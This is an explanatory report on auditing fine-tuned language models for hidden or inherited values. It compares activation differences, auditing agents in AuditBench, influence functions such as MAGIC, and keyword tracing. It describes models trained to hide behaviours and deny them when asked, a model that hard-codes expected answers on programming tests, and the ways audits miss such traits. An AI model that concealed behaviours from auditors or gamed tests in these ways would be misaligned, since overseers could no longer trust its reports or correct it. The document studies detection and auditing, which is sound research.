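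To measure how much an auditor could learn this way, Minder and colleagues gave the tokens and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5. They tested it on 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six were hiding a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. The agent could also send up to five prompts to the starting model and the trained one. Its rivals had ordinary answers but no activations, and could send up to 50 prompts. Another model graded each description of the training from 1 to 5:

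| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

### Recovering the topic is not recovering the value

The large gap in the first column is less useful for auditing values than it looks. For the false-fact models, an agent earned a 2 by naming the topic, such as cake baking. A higher grade required specific claims from the documents, such as an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. Someone who trains a model on a bioethics journal already knows the topic, so an audit that only names it gives them no new information.

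The second column is closer to what she needs but less stable. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the share of models graded 4 or higher was 60%, twice the original figure. The training documents also stated the details outright, rather than leaving them as premises that their writers took for granted.

A list of tokens is especially likely to miss a premise. "Patient", "consent" and "family" could top the list whether a journal put patients or families first. Steering may reveal more, because it produces sentences, which can express a position. The financial model's steered answer, for example, promoted risk as well as mentioning returns.

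The auditor could use a matched control here too, subtracting the δ of a model trained on kidney research from the δ of the bioethics model. This should cancel out much of what the two have in common, such as medicine and academic prose. Nobody seems to have tried this on a value absorbed from published writing.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document shares a subject, the model can lower its loss by always favoring that subject. They tested this by removing the change along δ from the activations of three trained models. All three then predicted the training documents less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

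Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding only 4,000 unrelated passages to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less firmly, so weaker learning explains part of the fainter trace. But when the researchers mixed ordinary chat data with the harmful advice, the traces shrank while the broad misalignment largely remained. A faint trace is therefore poor evidence that a value hasn't transferred.

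Training on published writing may leave fainter traces than the training in these experiments did. The researchers examined three models that others had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, using more varied data. The traces were almost absent, though an agent that saw them still did better than one that could only ask questions. The researchers found no clear trace when they compared base models with their chat versions. A scholar's collected papers are probably more varied than 40,000 documents about one false fact, but less varied than the data used to train a general assistant. Sixty papers are also a much smaller set, and training on fewer documents weakened the traces.

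### How often auditing agents find a hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison of tools. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then trained the models not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

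With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than as an assistant. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about four points. None of these tools compared a model with its starting model, so the results don't show how well comparing the two models' activations would have worked.

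One of the activation tools was a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as recognisable features. It helped the agent investigate a model that criticised specific laws on AI. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with conversation alone, and in eight when it also had the autoencoder. The tool showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But two tools that elicited more varied text did better, with 15 successes each, and across all the models the autoencoder made little difference.

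The agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor of the bioethics model could likewise fail to follow up on a feature for "patient autonomy", because she would expect it in any model trained on medical ethics.

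The conspicuousness of a value seems to have mattered as much as the tool. One set of models had a strong value of protecting animals and withheld information from users who might harm them. The agent identified this value in 60 of 64 runs through conversation alone. Scepticism about regulation that appears only when a user raises a specific law is much easier to miss than a refusal to answer, and most inherited assumptions are probably closer to that kind of scepticism.

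In some ways, implanted behaviours are easier to find than inherited assumptions. The researchers used 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents per behaviour, and the agent knew there was a behaviour to find. They acknowledge that such narrow training may be easier to audit than training in which a problem emerges diffusely. But their models had also learned to conceal the behaviour, which made it much harder to find. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger kind.

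Training a model on a journal doesn't teach it to conceal what it learned, but questioning the model may still reveal little. This is because bioethics papers describe patients and physicians, whereas the synthetic documents described the model's own behavior.

An auditor may also have a trained model but not its training texts. Methods that search the weights for learned behaviours would suit that situation, and Ye and colleagues point to several recent ones.

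### Influence functions

Data attribution starts from an answer and works back to the texts. Its central idea is to ask how the answer would change if one text counted slightly more during training. Give each training text i a weight w_i that multiplies its loss. The weight is normally 1, and a weight of 0 leaves the text out. Let f be a measurement of the finished model, such as the log-probability it gives to a particular answer. The influence of text i is

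I_i = ∂f / ∂w_i, with every weight equal to 1

This is the rate at which f changes as the text's weight increases. A positive influence means that giving the text more weight would make the answer more probable. The influences also give an estimate for other sets of weights:

f(new weights) ≈ f(original weights) + Σ (w_i − 1) × I_i

Suppose f is −1.20 and one paper has an influence of 0.04. Leaving that paper out changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted value of f is −1.24 and the probability of the answer would fall by about 4%.

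Calculating a text's influence is difficult because changing its weight affects every later step of training. Most methods for large models approximate the influence. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate it exactly for one training run by working backwards through the steps. They tested the results by removing random sets of 1% of the training examples, retraining, and comparing the model's actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

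According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the calculation for a training run of T steps takes T + T log T training steps. If the logarithm is to base 2, a run of 1,000 steps needs about 11,000. One calculation predicts the effect of removing any set of texts, but only on one measurement, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). An auditor with 200 questions would therefore do well to combine them into a single average score before starting.

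She should also base the measurement on pairs of prepared answers that use the same vocabulary, as in the survey-style tests described earlier. Otherwise, the papers that rank as most influential may just be the ones that use the word "autonomy" most.

A premise that all the texts share creates a further problem, because each text then has little influence of its own. In an invented example, training on n papers that share a premise raises a model's score by

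2 × (1 − e^(−n/10))

Forty papers raise the score by 1.96. By then the model has almost finished learning the premise, so each paper has an influence of only about 0.0037. Removing all forty would lower the score by 1.96, but adding up their influences predicts a drop of only 0.15. The tests on Gemma 2B removed only 1% of the examples, so they don't show how accurate the method is in a case like this. A matched control is better for studying a premise that a whole journal shares.

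### An attempt to trace the effect of wording

The researchers who compared different wordings of animal-welfare passages first tried using MAGIC to find out whether passages with a given feature influenced the model's answers more than their matched counterparts did. They began with 100 pairs and expanded the set to 250, 500 and finally 1,000.

These effects shrank towards zero as more data was added, whereas a real effect should become clearer. Some of the largest changed sign between versions of the dataset. When the researchers checked the predictions by leaving out subsets of the passages, the results varied with the random order of training. In some runs the calculation failed numerically.

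They attribute the failure to the similarity of the passages. Two sentences about the same trapped animal change the model's weights in nearly the same direction, and the effects of training order can easily obscure the small remaining difference. This doesn't contradict the 0.97 correlation, because Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data to predict how one particular model would have turned out, whereas the question about wording concerns the average effect over many possible orders.

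Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging exact results over several runs would answer the second kind of question, but measuring a weak effect may take many runs. If the standard deviation between training orders is ten times the effect, an auditor needs about 400 runs to reduce the standard error to half the effect.

MAGIC did much better when the texts differed in subject. *Small edits, large models* (2026) applied it to 236 documents, a mix of Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates and unrelated Wikipedia text. The researchers ranked the documents by their influence on 80 queries about animal welfare and repeated the training in five random orders. The advocates' edits took the top ten places every time. These edits had little influence on the model's predictions about the same companies and politicians in general.

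This is good evidence that the method can find texts about animal welfare when the queries are about animal welfare, though a keyword search might have produced a similar list. It is much weaker evidence that the method could find which of sixty bioethics papers taught a model to put patients before families, since all sixty are about medicine and may share that premise.

The two lines of work also differ on which texts matter most. The most influential Wikipedia edits recorded concrete facts, such as a restaurant's dated promise to improve animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), which appears to be the full paper on the wording experiment, favours moralised and evaluative passages over concrete sensory ones. These results do not directly contradict each other, because a dated promise and the sound of claws on metal are concrete in different ways. A text can also help a model predict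 other text about animal welfare without changing the views it expresses.

Training separate models on groups of texts worked for the wording of the passages, where attribution had failed, probably because the small effects of many similar passages could add up. A trainer who suspects a particular set of papers can similarly train one copy of the model with them and another with comparable papers in their place.

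### Shared vocabulary

A simpler way to connect outputs with training texts is to compare their words. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, did this with Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday moral rules drawn partly from Reddit. They selected rules about fairness and cheating and had GPT-5 mini write self-interested counterparts. For each of three open models, they fine-tuned one copy on the original rules and another on the counterparts.

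The models responded to dilemmas in which, for example, an assistant discovers that its user is hiding a financial secret from a partner. Each model had to choose whether to reveal the secret and explain why. Two researchers classified a sample of the explanations without knowing which model had written them. With no special instructions, the Llama model trained on the self-interested rules justified its choice by self-interest in 85% of cases, while the original Llama mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. The sample seems to have contained only 20 explanations for each combination of model and instructions, so 85% would be 17 explanations, but the difference is still large. An instruction to be honest and fair removed the difference completely.

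To compare word use, Nguyen and colleagues chose a list of self-interested and prosocial keywords and counted how often each occurred per 1,000 tokens. The rank correlations between the frequencies in the self-interested training texts and in the outputs of models trained on them were 0.81 to 0.90. For the original rules and the models trained on them, the correlations were 0.76 to 0.86. The researchers treat these correlations as part of an audit trail from a model's justifications back to its training data.

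High correlations of this kind can easily arise without any transfer. Some words are common in almost all writing about moral problems and others are rare, so their frequency rankings would be similar even in two unrelated sets of texts. A better test would compare the self-interested texts with the outputs of a model that never trained on them. If that correlation were also about 0.8, the continuity would not be evidence that the training had any effect.

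The researchers' other word measure doesn't support simply tracing a value in the outputs back to particular training texts. They looked for the phrases that best distinguished the self-interested material from the rest, first in the training texts and then in the outputs. By their overlap scores, about 14 to 18 of the top 30 phrases appeared on both lists. But across all the shared phrases, the two rankings had a correlation of about −0.7, so the phrases most distinctive of self-interest in the training texts tended to be among the least distinctive in the outputs.

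The training sets also differed in style. The self-interested scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the originals and used a vocabulary 3.9 times as large. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their word analysis can't cleanly separate the effects of style from those of norms. The models' choices and the blind classification of their explanations are better evidence that an outlook transferred, though here GPT-5 mini had deliberately written that outlook into the texts.

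The same words can also support opposite positions. All the models wrote about setting boundaries, which is ordinary advice for protecting people. But the Llama model trained on self-interested rules used "set clear boundary" to justify concealing information. Counting the phrase would have made it look as if the model still had its original caution.
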